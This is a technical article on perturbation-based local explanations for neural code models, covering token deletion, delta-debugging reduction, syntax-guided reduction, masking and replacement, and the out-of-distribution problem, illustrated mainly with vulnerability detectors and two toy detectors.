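# Perturbation-based local explanations for neural code models: token deletion, noise injection and fidelity

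## What is being explained, and what does it mean to perturb a program?

A neural code model is a neural network that takes source code as input. Some write code or describe it in English, while others classify it, for example by whether it contains a security vulnerability. A perturbation-based explanation tries to find which parts of one piece of code led to one output, by changing the code a little at a time and recording how the output changes. Researchers developed most of the methods for images and ordinary text, and brought them to security software in the late 2010s. The practical motive is to reduce how much code a security analyst has to read when a detector flags a two-hundred-line function and returns nothing else.

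### From source code to a probability

The model receives code as a sequence of tokens, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Each token is a unit of code such as an identifier, operator, keyword, constant or bracket, or sometimes a piece of one. The line `V1=V2-8;` splits into six tokens, counting the semicolon. A vulnerability detector, the main case from here on, estimates the probability M(x) that the code is vulnerable. It assigns the label "vulnerable" if M(x) is at least 0.5 and "not vulnerable" otherwise. The inputs at which the label changes form the decision boundary. A large change in probability can leave the label the same, as when M(x) falls from 0.95 to 0.55, and a tiny change can flip it, as when M(x) falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

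What x contains depends on the detector, and this limits what any explanation can point to. *VulDeePecker* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018) describes an early deep-learning detector for C and C++ that takes "code gadgets" as input rather than whole functions. A code gadget is a set of statements, not necessarily adjacent, linked because one uses a value that another computes (data dependency) or determines whether another runs (control dependency). VulDeePecker builds each gadget around a call to a library function. In the paper's worked example, the call is `strcpy(buf, str)`, on line 9 of a short program. Tracing `buf` backwards gives lines 4, 5 and 9. Tracing `str` backwards leads out of the function into its caller and gives lines 13, 15, 18, 19, 2 and 9. Merging these two program slices and dropping the repeated line gives an eight-line gadget in the order 13, 15, 18, 19, 2, 4, 5, 9.

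The system then strips comments and renames the programmer's variables and functions to VAR1, VAR2, FUN1 and so on. It splits the result into tokens, maps each token to a vector, and pads or cuts the sequence to a fixed length. The classifier is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the sequence in both directions. Li and colleagues assembled 61,638 gadgets for training and testing, 17,725 of them vulnerable because of buffer errors or resource-management errors.

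VulDeePecker's successor, *SySeVR* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018), started slices from array uses, pointer uses and arithmetic expressions as well as library calls, and covered 126 vulnerability types. It also followed control dependency, which VulDeePecker had left out. This matters especially for security code because a bounds check computes no value that the later copy uses, so a slice that follows only data can omit the check. Of the six kinds of network tested on these slices, a bidirectional gated recurrent unit performed best, with an F1 score of 85.9% (F1 combines precision with the share of vulnerable samples found).

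Explaining either system therefore means explaining its prediction about a slice. Code outside the slice cannot receive a score, and neither can a variable's original name, because the network receives only a placeholder such as VAR1.

Current vulnerability detectors include encoder models such as CodeBERT, fine-tuned to classify single functions, and generative models that researchers prompt for a verdict, a justification or a trace of the data flow (*Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, 2026). Detectors can analyze anything from a function or a slice to a whole repository, but most research uses single functions. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) counted 81 papers on machine-learning detection at leading venues between 2020 and 2024, and 88% of them posed the problem as a yes-or-no question about one function.

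Transformer detectors generally keep the programmer's names but split unfamiliar ones into sub-word pieces, so one identifier may occupy several tokens. They also truncate code that exceeds a length limit, and the removed code cannot affect the prediction, even if it contains the flaw. In *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) allowed 510 tokens of code per function, and 426 of their vulnerable test functions exceeded that limit.

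### Explaining one prediction

A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one input, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across inputs and is much harder to obtain for a large network. Readers can easily mistake a local result ("the call to `memcpy` raised the score here") for a global one ("this detector reacts to `memcpy`"), which needs evidence from many inputs.

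Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, define a local explanation of a prediction on an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) as a vector r = (r₁, …, r_d), where rᵢ is the relevance of xᵢ to that prediction. A positive value counts towards the prediction and a negative one against it. Such a vector is called an attribution, and analysts usually view it as a heat map over the code.

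White-box methods need the network's parameters to compute r. A gradient method takes rᵢ = ∂y/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output y changes with input xᵢ. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backward through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total constant, until each input has a share.

Black-box methods repeatedly change a model's input and observe the output, without access to the model's internals. Warnecke and colleagues justify them with the example of auditing a remote learning service. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, make the same point about proprietary models that outsiders can reach only through a programming interface, where gradients are unavailable. The case is weaker when a company runs its own detector, because a black-box method ignores information the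 company could get from the network. Black-box methods also depend on what the interface returns. If it returns only a label, they can't detect changes in M(x) that stay on one side of 0.5.

### Three ways to change a line of C

To perturb a program, in this setting, is to change its tokens deliberately in order to observe the model's response. If x′ is the changed copy, the quantity of interest is usually the drop M(x) − M(x′), or whether the label flips. Take this line, and suppose that `buf` holds 64 bytes and `n` is an unsigned integer:

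`if (n <= 64) memcpy(buf, src, n);`

The line copies `n` bytes only if they fit. The table applies each kind of perturbation to one of its fifteen tokens, the operator `<=`.

| Perturbation | What the model receives | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | `if (n <= 64) memcpy(buf, src, n);` | 15 |
| Token deletion | `if (n 64) memcpy(buf, src, n);` | 14 |
| Masking | `if (n □ 64) memcpy(buf, src, n);` | 15 |
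| Noise injection, type-preserving | `if (n >= 64) memcpy(buf, src, n);` | 15 |
| Noise injection, not type-preserving | `if (n src 64) memcpy(buf, src, n);` | 15 |

Token deletion removes the operator and moves everything after it up one place. Masking keeps the operator's place but fills it with a neutral placeholder or, if the network's input vectors are accessible, a vector of zeros. Warnecke and colleagues used zeros when they tested explanations of VulDeePecker. For an Android malware detector, they overwrote instructions with the "no-op" instruction, which does nothing when the program runs. Noise injection replaces the operator with another token, and it is type-preserving when the new token is of the same kind, here another comparison operator.

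With `>=`, the line is still valid C, but it now copies only when `n` is 64 or more. This makes a buffer overflow possible, so a detector would be right to raise its score. The version with the deletion is not a valid program, so it has no correct score. How much the choice of perturbation changes the explanation is an empirical question.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

Suppose a detector flags a function as vulnerable and an explanation highlights four tokens. One can ask whether those tokens drove the output, whether a security expert would have picked them, and whether the function is vulnerable. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

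Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They conclude that tests of fidelity should not use human judgement, because someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, so human raters can only report plausibility. They rule out human-provided correct answers for a similar reason. Wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may well look wrong to an expert, which is often why it is useful.

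Their thought experiment shows how a user study can mislead. An imaginary system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with any prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can persuade whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

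Recent work on language models makes the same distinction between fidelity and plausibility. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions about text, scores each attribution method on both. It measures fidelity by removing or masking words and recording the model's response, and plausibility partly by comparison with words that human annotators had highlighted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. That view seems right for code as well, since any short list of tokens leaves out something the network computed.

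The answers differ in a real case from vulnerability detection. Pintore and colleagues examined a function whose flaw is an unchecked `strcpy` on line 14. A CodeBERT detector correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but the attribution gave high relevance to other lines, including a `memcpy` on line 18. A possible reason is that `memcpy` is more common than `strcpy` in the detector's training data, the Devign dataset. Of 10,018 vulnerable functions in that dataset, 766 contain `memcpy` and 36 contain `strcpy`.

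So the prediction was correct, but the explanation was implausible. It is less clear whether the explanation was faithful, because it came from the network's attention weights, which Pintore and colleagues consider unreliable. They therefore repeated the comparison with layer-wise relevance propagation and a gradient method, and the overlap with the known vulnerable lines stayed low. Their most accurate detector had an F1 score of 0.93 but an average overlap of between 0.08 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

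The overlap measure makes this look somewhat worse than it is, because it divides the relevance on vulnerable lines by a total that grows with the relevance on all other lines. In the `strcpy` function, line 14 received about 0.35 of the maximum relevance and the overlap was 0.04. If line 14 had received the full maximum and the other lines had stayed the same, the overlap would still have been only about 0.12. Part of the low average may therefore come from relevance spread thinly over many lines, and part from functions whose vulnerable line fell beyond the length limit. The average of 0.1 does not mean "nine-tenths wrong", though the finding that these detectors rely heavily on non-vulnerable lines would probably hold after correcting for both effects.

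*Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured both the fidelity of explanations and their agreement with the known flaw, and found that high fidelity is evidently weak evidence of high agreement. For one detector that reads programs as graphs, the explanations had fidelity scores of 74% to 92% but covered 7% to 64% of the lines that trigger the vulnerability.

The labels make correctness difficult to interpret. Risse and colleagues give the example of a function that divides by one of its parameters and crashes if the parameter is zero. The function alone does not show whether any caller ever passes zero. They found that more than 90% of the functions they studied in the most widely used datasets could not be classified as vulnerable or safe without such context. Yet a simple classifier that received only word counts scored about as well as leading detectors. A prediction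 can therefore match its label for reasons unrelated to security, and a faithful explanation would have to include those reasons.

### Two toy detectors

Nobody has an independent record of what drove a trained network's output to check an explanation against, so it helps to have cases where the whole function is known in advance. Suppose a snippet contains two risky calls, A and B, and two detectors respond only to these calls. Let a = 1 if call A is present and 0 if it is missing, and define b the same way for call B.

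The "either" detector outputs 0.9 if at least one call is present and 0.1 otherwise:

M_either = 0.1 + 0.8 · max(a, b)

The "both" detector outputs 0.9 only if the two calls are present together, and 0.1 otherwise:

M_both = 0.1 + 0.8 · a · b

| Calls present | a | b | "Either" detector | "Both" detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
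| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At the threshold of 0.5, each 0.9 in the table means "vulnerable" and each 0.1 means "not vulnerable". Both detectors assign the same label to the original snippet, shown in the first row.

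## What does deleting tokens show about a prediction?

The simplest deletion experiment removes one token, runs the model again and records how far the probability falls. Doing this for every token gives each one a score:

sᵢ = M(x) − M(x without xᵢ)

This is called leave-one-out scoring. A token with a positive score counts towards "vulnerable". The method requires one query per token plus one for the original, so the `memcpy` line needs 16 queries and a 500-token function needs 501.

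Each score measures the effect of a single deletion from the full program. In the "both" detector, deleting either call lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1, so each call scores 0.8. In the "either" detector, each call scores 0 because the other call keeps the output at 0.9. Later methods delete tokens in combination because of zeros like these.

### Deleting statements and comparing with attention

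Many networks contain an attention layer, which computes a weight for each part of the input before combining the parts. These weights come with every prediction, while deletion needs a new query for each change, so attention would be more convenient if the two agreed. Bui, Yu and Jiang (2019), in *AutoFocus*, tested this on a graph-based network that recognises which of ten sorting algorithms a Java program implements. The network was 85% accurate on about 200 test programs, held out from a set of 1,023. They deleted statements rather than tokens, recorded the change in the network's confidence in the correct algorithm, and correlated it with the attention on the deleted statement. The correlation averaged 0.65 across test programs, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

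Bui and colleagues call this correlation of 0.65 strong and conclude that attention can serve as an explanation. That seems generous, because the correlation leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, and some of the agreement may come from the size of the statements. A statement's attention score is the sum of the attention on everything inside it, and deleting a statement also deletes whatever is nested in it, so a long loop will tend to score high on both measures however the network uses it. The printed formula subtracts the confidence before deletion from the confidence after it, which would give important statements negative scores. The positive correlation therefore makes sense only if the computation used the size of the change or the opposite sign.

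They suggest, among other future work, deleting several elements at once to find the least code that still gives the correct classification. Software engineers already had an algorithm for this search, which differs from leave-one-out scoring.

### Delta debugging, step by step

Reduction is a search for the smallest part of a program on which the model still makes the same prediction. Trying every subset of n tokens takes 2ⁿ queries, which is 32,768 for the fifteen-token line and far too many to run for a whole function.

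The usual shortcut comes from debugging. In July 1999 the Mozilla browser project had more than 370 open bug reports that still had to be reduced to the part that caused the failure. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) describes an algorithm that automates this work, called ddmin for "minimizing delta debugging". In one case it reduced 95 user actions that crashed the browser to 3, and 896 lines of HTML to one, in a total of 139 test runs.

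To explain a prediction, one replaces "the program still crashes" with "the model still gives the same label". The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Split the program into two chunks.
2. Run the model on each chunk alone. If one chunk keeps the prediction, throw away everything else and return to step 1 with that chunk.
3. If no chunk does, run the model on each complement, meaning the program without one chunk. If a complement keeps the prediction, discard the missing chunk and return to step 2 with the chunks that remain.
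4. If no complement does either, split the program into twice as many chunks, or into single tokens if there are too few for that, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when every chunk is a single token and deleting any one of them loses the prediction.

Hildebrandt and Zeller work through an input of eight pieces in which the outcome needs pieces 1, 7 and 8 together. In terms of a prediction, the search goes like this:

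| Pieces remaining | What the algorithm tries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Each half alone | Neither keeps the prediction |
| 1 to 8 | Each quarter alone, then the program without each quarter | Works without 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | The program without each pair | Works without 5 and 6 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | Each piece alone, then the program without each piece | Works without 2 |
| 1, 7, 8 | The program without each piece | Nothing more can go |

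This takes 17 different queries (the paper's count of 19 includes two repeats). The worst case for n pieces is n² + 3n queries, or 88 here. If a single piece is responsible and every fragment containing it works, the maximum is 2 log₂ n, or 6.

The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any single remaining token loses the prediction. Removing two or more tokens at once may still preserve it, unless the model has a property that Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, call monotony. Here, monotony would mean that if a fragment has lost the prediction, every smaller part of that fragment has lost it too, so if no single deletion preserves the prediction, no larger deletion can.

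This is not guaranteed for neural networks. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) shows delta debugging getting stuck on a Java method that a graph-based network correctly named `addItem`. The search stopped at a fragment of five elements, `size`, `return`, `mItems`, `add` and `position`, which was 1-minimal because removing any one of them changed the prediction. But `mItems.add()` alone was enough to produce the same prediction, so the fragment was more than twice as large as necessary.

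Delta debugging also assumes that the empty input lacks the property in question. If a detector labels an empty snippet "not vulnerable", as both toy detectors do, this assumption fails whenever the prediction is "not vulnerable". Reduction may then leave one arbitrary token or none, which explains very little, so the method is much better suited to explaining "vulnerable" predictions.

Recent papers still use delta debugging. *SkillReducer* (2026) uses it to shorten the descriptions that route tasks to the skills of language-model agents, keeping the clauses needed for correct routing, and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies it to the worked examples in prompts.

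### SIVAND

The tool SIVAND brought delta debugging to neural code models. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) applied it to two tasks in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*. In method naming, a model predicts a Java method's name from its body. They used Code2Vec and Code2Seq for this task, which represent a program as paths through its syntax tree and so accept only code that parses. In variable misuse, a model looks for a wrongly used variable in a Python function and identifies the right one. For this task they used a recurrent network and a small six-layer transformer, both of which accept any sequence of tokens.

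The main results cover 1,000 correct predictions for each naming model and 2,000 for each misuse model, half of them on functions without a bug. The original programs averaged about 80 tokens.

| Model | Task | Removable tokens deleted | Candidates tried per program | Time per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | Method naming | 62% | 351 | 106 s |
| Code2Seq | Method naming | 61% | 355 | 59 s |
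| Recurrent network | Variable misuse | 94% | 237 | 3.7 s |
| Transformer | Variable misuse | 89% | 241 | 3.0 s |

The percentages for the two tasks are not comparable. In variable misuse, SIVAND had to keep every occurrence of a variable because each was a possible answer, and the percentages exclude those tokens. A 94% reduction therefore left more than 6% of the function. Across all models and tasks, the final programs had between a fifth and a half as many tokens as the originals.

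In one example, Code2Vec correctly predicts the name `onCreate` for an Android method that calls `super.onCreate(savedInstanceState)` and then `setContentView(...)`. SIVAND, deleting single characters in this case, reduced the method to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` without changing the prediction. It deleted the Android-specific call and the word `super` early, with almost no drop in probability. The probability fell from 1.0 to 0.46 partway through, rose to 0.86 as SIVAND deleted more code, and ended at 0.79. The rise is another sign that these models are not monotone.

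Rabin and colleagues conclude that the models take shortcuts, relying on small syntactic patterns and hardly at all on the function as a whole. The example shows that Code2Vec could produce this name without the Android cues. It doesn't show whether those cues affected the prediction on the original method, since deleting everything else first may change the remaining call's effect on the prediction. Most of the intermediate programs also look nothing like the training data, which makes every deletion result harder to interpret.

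SIVAND reduced programs with wrong predictions about as much as those with right ones, by 65% on average compared with 63%, so the size of a reduced program does not indicate whether the prediction was right. The tokens SIVAND kept overlapped with the tokens of highest attention by 64% for Code2Vec and 73% for Code2Seq. But SIVAND kept nearly 40% of the tokens in those programs, so a random selection of the same size would overlap by roughly 40%. The agreement is therefore above chance but moderate, like the correlation in *AutoFocus*.

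Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that reduction cannot express a feature such as the number of lines, because it can only return pieces of the input. Reduction is also slow on large datasets. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) puts the time for 10,000 functions at hundreds of hours, which fits the table, since 10,000 methods at 106 seconds each take almost 300 hours.

### Deleting branches of the syntax tree

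About nine in ten of the candidates that SIVAND generated for the naming models did not parse, so it spent most of its computation on programs that the models could not process. Software engineers had already developed reducers that avoid this by using the structure of the input. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) lists two that follow syntax, HDD and Perses, and one, ProbDD, that estimates the probability that each element will remain in the reduced input.

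*Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) replaced delta debugging with Perses, which parses the program into a tree and tries to delete whole branches. Perses considers only deletions that leave the program syntactically valid, and accepts one only if the prediction stays the same. It repeats this until it can delete no more branches.

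They compared the two versions on 350 Java methods with the same two naming models. Perses removed 20% more tokens on average. It needed about 5 reduction steps, while delta debugging needed around 20 on most kinds of method and more than 50 on methods of about 100 lines. On those long methods, Perses took about 8 minutes and delta debugging around 17. These times exclude loading the model, which delta debugging did only once but Perses did at every step, so Perses probably saved less time in practice while it still reloaded the model.

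Perses's output was also easier to read. For methods named `equals`, the programs reduced by delta debugging contained 30 different tokens, and those reduced by Perses contained 12. Across the ten most common method names, the totals were 324 and 238. Both versions found about 50 "key" tokens, meaning tokens that appeared in at least half of the reduced programs for a name, so the extra tokens Perses removed were mostly specific to single inputs. For methods named `get`, neither version found a key token for Code2Seq, which shows that a set of local explanations need not provide a global one.

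Rabin and colleagues also tested whether the surviving tokens mattered by renaming variables and counting changed predictions. In the original programs, renaming a key variable changed the prediction 15% to 38% of the time, compared with 11% to 14% for renaming any variable. In the reduced programs, 31% to 65% of renamings changed the prediction, but this is weaker evidence because a reduced program is by construction one on which small further deletions change the prediction.

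### Tokens that change the confidence and not the label

Reduction as described so far ignores changes in probability that don't change the label. In *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code*, Rabin, Hussain and colleagues (2023) selected the discarded steps in which the label stayed the same but the probability moved by at least 0.1. They call the tokens deleted in these steps distractors.

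In one example, deleting `throw` and `new` from a Java method lowered Code2Seq's probability for its predicted name from 0.86 to 0.75. In another, deleting the variable name `otherCast` and a dot raised the probability from 0.32 to 0.44. The study covered seven models and four tasks, with 1,000 programs for each task. Two of the models, one recurrent and one convolutional, were vulnerability detectors trained on small synthetic C functions with and without buffer overflows. At least one deletion raised the predicted probability in 46% of programs for the recurrent detector and 55% for the convolutional one. The figure was about 95% for both models tested on variable misuse.

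The largest changes for the two detectors were between 0.48 and 0.50, which is about as large as a change can be in a two-label detector without crossing the threshold and flipping the label.

Rabin and colleagues use "distractor" for two different kinds of token. They introduce it for tokens that cast doubt on a prediction, such as `otherCast`, whose removal made the model more confident. But their definition also includes tokens whose removal makes the model less confident, which are ordinary supporting evidence. They measure these changes in confidence at successive steps of a reduction, so each change reflects the removal of a group of tokens from a program that has already lost others. A leave-one-out score for the original program could differ, even in sign. The most frequent distractors were `if`, `for`, `return`, `=` and semicolons, which are also among the most common tokens in any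 program, and the study does not correct for that.

### Necessary and sufficient

Leave-one-out scoring and reduction can disagree completely about the same token, and neither need be mistaken. They test different relations between a set of tokens S and a prediction:

- S is **sufficient** if the model makes the same prediction on S alone.
- S is **necessary** if the model's prediction changes when S is missing from the original program.

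Reduction searches for a small set of tokens that is sufficient for the prediction, while leave-one-out scoring searches for single tokens that are necessary, or nearly so. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) also addresses necessity, by searching for realistic edits that change the prediction. A set S is sufficient exactly when deleting everything outside S does not change the prediction, which means that the rest of the program is not necessary.

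*SkillReducer* describes the output of delta debugging as a set in which every remaining element is individually necessary. This is true within the reduced program, but not necessarily in the original, where other tokens may be able to support the same prediction.

In WheaCha, Wang and colleagues divide a program into "wheat", the features that define the prediction, and "chaff", the rest. Wheat must come from the original program and be both sufficient and necessary for the prediction, and no smaller set may meet those conditions. In the `addItem` method, `mItems.add()` is wheat. It is sufficient because the model predicts `addItem` from it alone, and necessary because the model predicts `retQueue` when it is missing.

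Their argument against SIVAND uses the same method. The statement `log("Add item;")` is also sufficient for the prediction `addItem`, but removing it from the full method barely changes the model's probabilities. They infer that the model does not use the statement, and conclude that looking only for sufficient features is a flawed way to explain predictions. They add that removing the tokens SIVAND finds almost never changes the original prediction.

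The observation is good, but the inference goes too far. Like the `log` statement, call A in the "either" detector is sufficient alone, and removing it changes nothing, yet the detector's formula contains the variable a. A token can therefore be redundant in one program and still be something the model responds to. The `log` example is consistent with a model that ignores the statement whenever better evidence is present, and also with a model for which either of two cues is enough.

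To find wheat, the tool HuoYan first tries single statements, then pairs, then larger groups. Over more than a million programs, it never needed more than three statements. It then deletes what it can from the statements it has found. Where deletion fails, it tries replacing a name with one the model has never seen, in case only the kind of expression matters. Wang and colleagues ran HuoYan on code2vec, CodeBERT and two graph-based networks. The wheat averaged 6 to 10 tokens, compared with 10 to 17 for delta debugging under the same two conditions, and consisted only of identifiers in 49% to 78% of cases. The search has no theoretical guarantee of finding the minimum, so they also spent almost three months searching exhaustively for smaller wheat in 79,208 short or easy cases. They found none, which is unusually strong support for this kind of search.

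### Reducing the two toy detectors

Delta debugging on the "both" detector starts with calls A and B. Each call alone scores 0.1, so neither can be removed and the reduced program contains both. On the "either" detector, it tests A alone first, gets 0.9 and discards B. If it had tested B first, it would have discarded A, so which call remains in the reduced program depends only on the order of the tests.

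| Method | "Either" detector | "Both" detector |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores for A and B | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Smallest sufficient set | A, or B | A and B |
| Smallest necessary set | A and B | A, or B |
| WheaCha's wheat | A and B | A and B |

WheaCha returns both calls for two detectors with different logic. In the "either" detector, A alone is not necessary because B is still there, so the wheat has to include both calls. In the "both" detector, A alone is not sufficient. Requiring both sufficiency and necessity avoids an arbitrary choice between substitutes, but the result no longer shows whether the tokens are substitutes or work only together. The rows for sufficiency and necessity distinguish the two detectors only if the analyst knows that the alternatives exist. An analyst who runs a reducer once on the "either" detector sees only call A, and may wrongly conclude that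 rewriting it would clear the warning, when call B would still trigger it.

The same thing happens with trained networks. Code2Vec correctly named one Java method `main`. When Rabin and colleagues reduced the method by deleting nodes of its syntax tree, they were left with `void f(String args) {}`, which suggests that the prediction relied on the signature. When they deleted characters instead, the remaining code included a call to `Main`, which suggests that it relied on the body. In later work with Perses, they got three different minimal programs for one Code2Seq prediction by deleting characters, tokens and branches, and they treat these programs as complementary explanations.

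In *WheaCha*, Wang and colleagues also retrained their models on extra data that included program fragments, then explained the same predictions again. The wheat was identical in 92% to 97% of programs, while SIVAND's result was identical in only 38% to 46%. They attribute SIVAND's changes to the unfamiliar fragments on which it queries the model. That may well be part of the cause, but a reducer that returns the first sufficient set it finds could also switch from one set to another after a slight change in the model, even if the model still responds to both. A prediction can have more than one minimal program, so two different reductions do not show that either is wrong.

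## Should a token be deleted, masked or replaced?

Most of the results so far came from deleting code. The drop M(x) − M(x′) depends on both the original x and the changed copy x′. Deleting, masking and replacing a token produce different copies, so they can give the same token three different scores without any of them being wrong.

### One operator, seven changed lines

In the earlier line `if (n <= 64) memcpy(buf, src, n);`, where `buf` holds 64 bytes, deleting `<=` leaves `if (n 64)`, which no C compiler accepts. Fourteen of the fifteen possible single-token deletions in this line break the syntax. The exception is deleting `memcpy`, which leaves `(buf, src, n);`, a legal statement that does nothing. Leave-one-out scoring therefore compares a working program almost entirely with code that does not parse.

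Masking gives `if (n □ 64)`, and the placeholder may be unfamiliar to the network. CodeBERT was pretrained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask symbol appeared often in its pretraining inputs, though not necessarily when it was fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities. The symbol would be entirely new to a detector trained only on ordinary code.

Type-preserving replacement keeps the line valid, but C has five other comparison operators to choose from:

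| Operator | When the line copies | Can `buf` overflow? |
|---|---|---|
| `<=` (original) | `n` is at most 64 | No |
| `<` | `n` is at most 63 | No |
| `==` | `n` is exactly 64 | No |
| `>=` | `n` is 64 or more | Yes |
| `>` | `n` is 65 or more | Yes |
| `!=` | `n` is anything except 64 | Yes |

A hypothetical perfect detector outputs 0.1 for safe code and 0.9 for unsafe code. Replacing `<=` with `<` or `==` leaves its output at 0.1, while replacing it with any of the other three comparison operators raises the output to 0.9. The measured effect of `<=` is therefore 0 or 0.8 depending on the replacement, and 0.48 on average over all five, so its score means little unless the explanation also states what replaced it.

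A replacement of the same type can also be a token that the model ranks as likely in that position. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) swapped tokens in short Python functions for others of the same category, then checked how highly a language model ranked each new token. Randomly chosen literals had a median rank of 3, because a program contains few numbers and most of them are small. Such a replacement can still matter a great deal for security. For example, changing `64` to `65` in the line above creates a one-byte overflow.

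The kind of perturbation can affect what a study concludes about a model. *Is Next Token Prediction Sufficient for GPT?* (2024) compared the internal vectors that Code Llama and StarCoder, two language models for code, compute for whole programs. Giving every variable and function a meaningless name didn't change a program's behaviour, but it made the program's vector less similar to the original's than an unrelated program's was. Shuffling a few lines broke the program, but its vector stayed more similar to the original's than that of another correct solution to the same problem. These models would therefore seem highly sensitive in a study that perturbed only names and nearly insensitive in one that perturbed only line order. Averaging the vectors over all tokens probably exaggerates the insensitivity to order.

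### Missing evidence or damaged input?

Suppose a detector outputs 0.2 for the safe line and 0.7 after `<=` is deleted. The detector may have relied on the comparison, or its output may rise for any line that doesn't parse, since its training data contained few or none. Such a line is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and its score can mix both effects. A simple control is to break the syntax somewhere that doesn't affect safety, for example by deleting the comma between `buf` and `src`. If the output again rises to about 0.7, the original rise is weak evidence that the detector relied on the comparison.

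In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word that mattered least to a model's confidence from English inputs, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. When they reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", a question about a passage on Nikola Tesla, to "did", the model gave the same correct answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions about text passages shrank to 2.3 words on average. People had an F1 score of 32 on the shortened questions, compared with 81 on the originals. When asked to choose between a shortened question and one with random words removed, they were split almost evenly.

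Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Nothing in ordinary training lowers a network's confidence on nonsensical input. The fragments that SIVAND produced from Java methods, such as `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, look like the same phenomenon in code.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to explanations based on inputs unlike the model's training data. Readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. Hase, Xie and Bansal reject the usual way of stating the problem. They argue that a given trained model's output clearly changed because part of the input was replaced, and that what the model would have done if such inputs were familiar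 is a question about a different model.

A clear example is a network trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word always produces the same input, a lone mask symbol. Every explanation then depends on the network's output for that symbol, which no training example has constrained.

They also compared five ways of removing tokens to see which disturb a model most. On two English tasks, they removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each method and took higher remaining accuracy as a sign that the damaged text was more familiar to the model. Accuracy stayed highest when they replaced tokens with a mask symbol or hid them from the network's attention layers. Compared with the best method, accuracy was up to 4.7 percentage points lower with deletion and up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors. Replacing tokens with samples from a language model and averaging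 the predictions was regularly more than 10 points worse.

That last result is surprising, because sampled replacements should look the most natural. A likely reason is that they add evidence as well as removing it. If a language model replaces "great" with "dull" in a film review, the text is still ordinary, but the prediction should change. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how strange the text is, and it makes realistic replacements in particular look stranger than they are.

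Researchers still disagree about masking. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) treats replacement with a mask symbol as free of out-of-distribution effects. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, list mask symbols among the causes of "missingness bias", a systematic shift in predictions when parts of the input are missing. The second view seems safer. Hase and colleagues found that masking was milder than most alternatives for two BERT-type models, which had seen mask symbols in pretraining, but they didn't show that it was neutral. Many generative models were never trained with such a symbol.

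Missingness bias has a simple measure. Sridhar and colleagues compare how often a model predicts each class on damaged inputs, q, with how often it does so on complete ones, p:

bias = Σ q(class) · ln( q(class) / p(class) )

If a detector calls half of all complete functions vulnerable, but only a fifth of the copies with random tokens deleted, the bias is 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.8 ln 1.6 ≈ 0.19. A bias of zero means the deletions did not change the share of functions called vulnerable. For code, some change may be legitimate, because deleting bounds checks at random would make more functions unsafe.

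Language models may react less strongly to broken code than one would expect. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models pairs of prompts that differed only by a small syntax error in a Python function, and asked whether the function was syntactically correct. Instruction-tuned models had error levels above 15%, and base models, which have had no such tuning, above 80%. A model that overlooks a syntax error when asked about it may not be affected much by a deleted operator. But the paper tested syntax judgements, so it provides only indirect evidence about vulnerability detectors.

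### Training on damaged inputs

One response is to train the model on damaged inputs. For each training example, Hase and colleagues added a copy that kept only 5% to 50% of the tokens, with the original label. Accuracy on intact inputs fell by 0.7 percentage points on average, while accuracy on damaged inputs rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between deletion, masking and the other methods almost disappeared.

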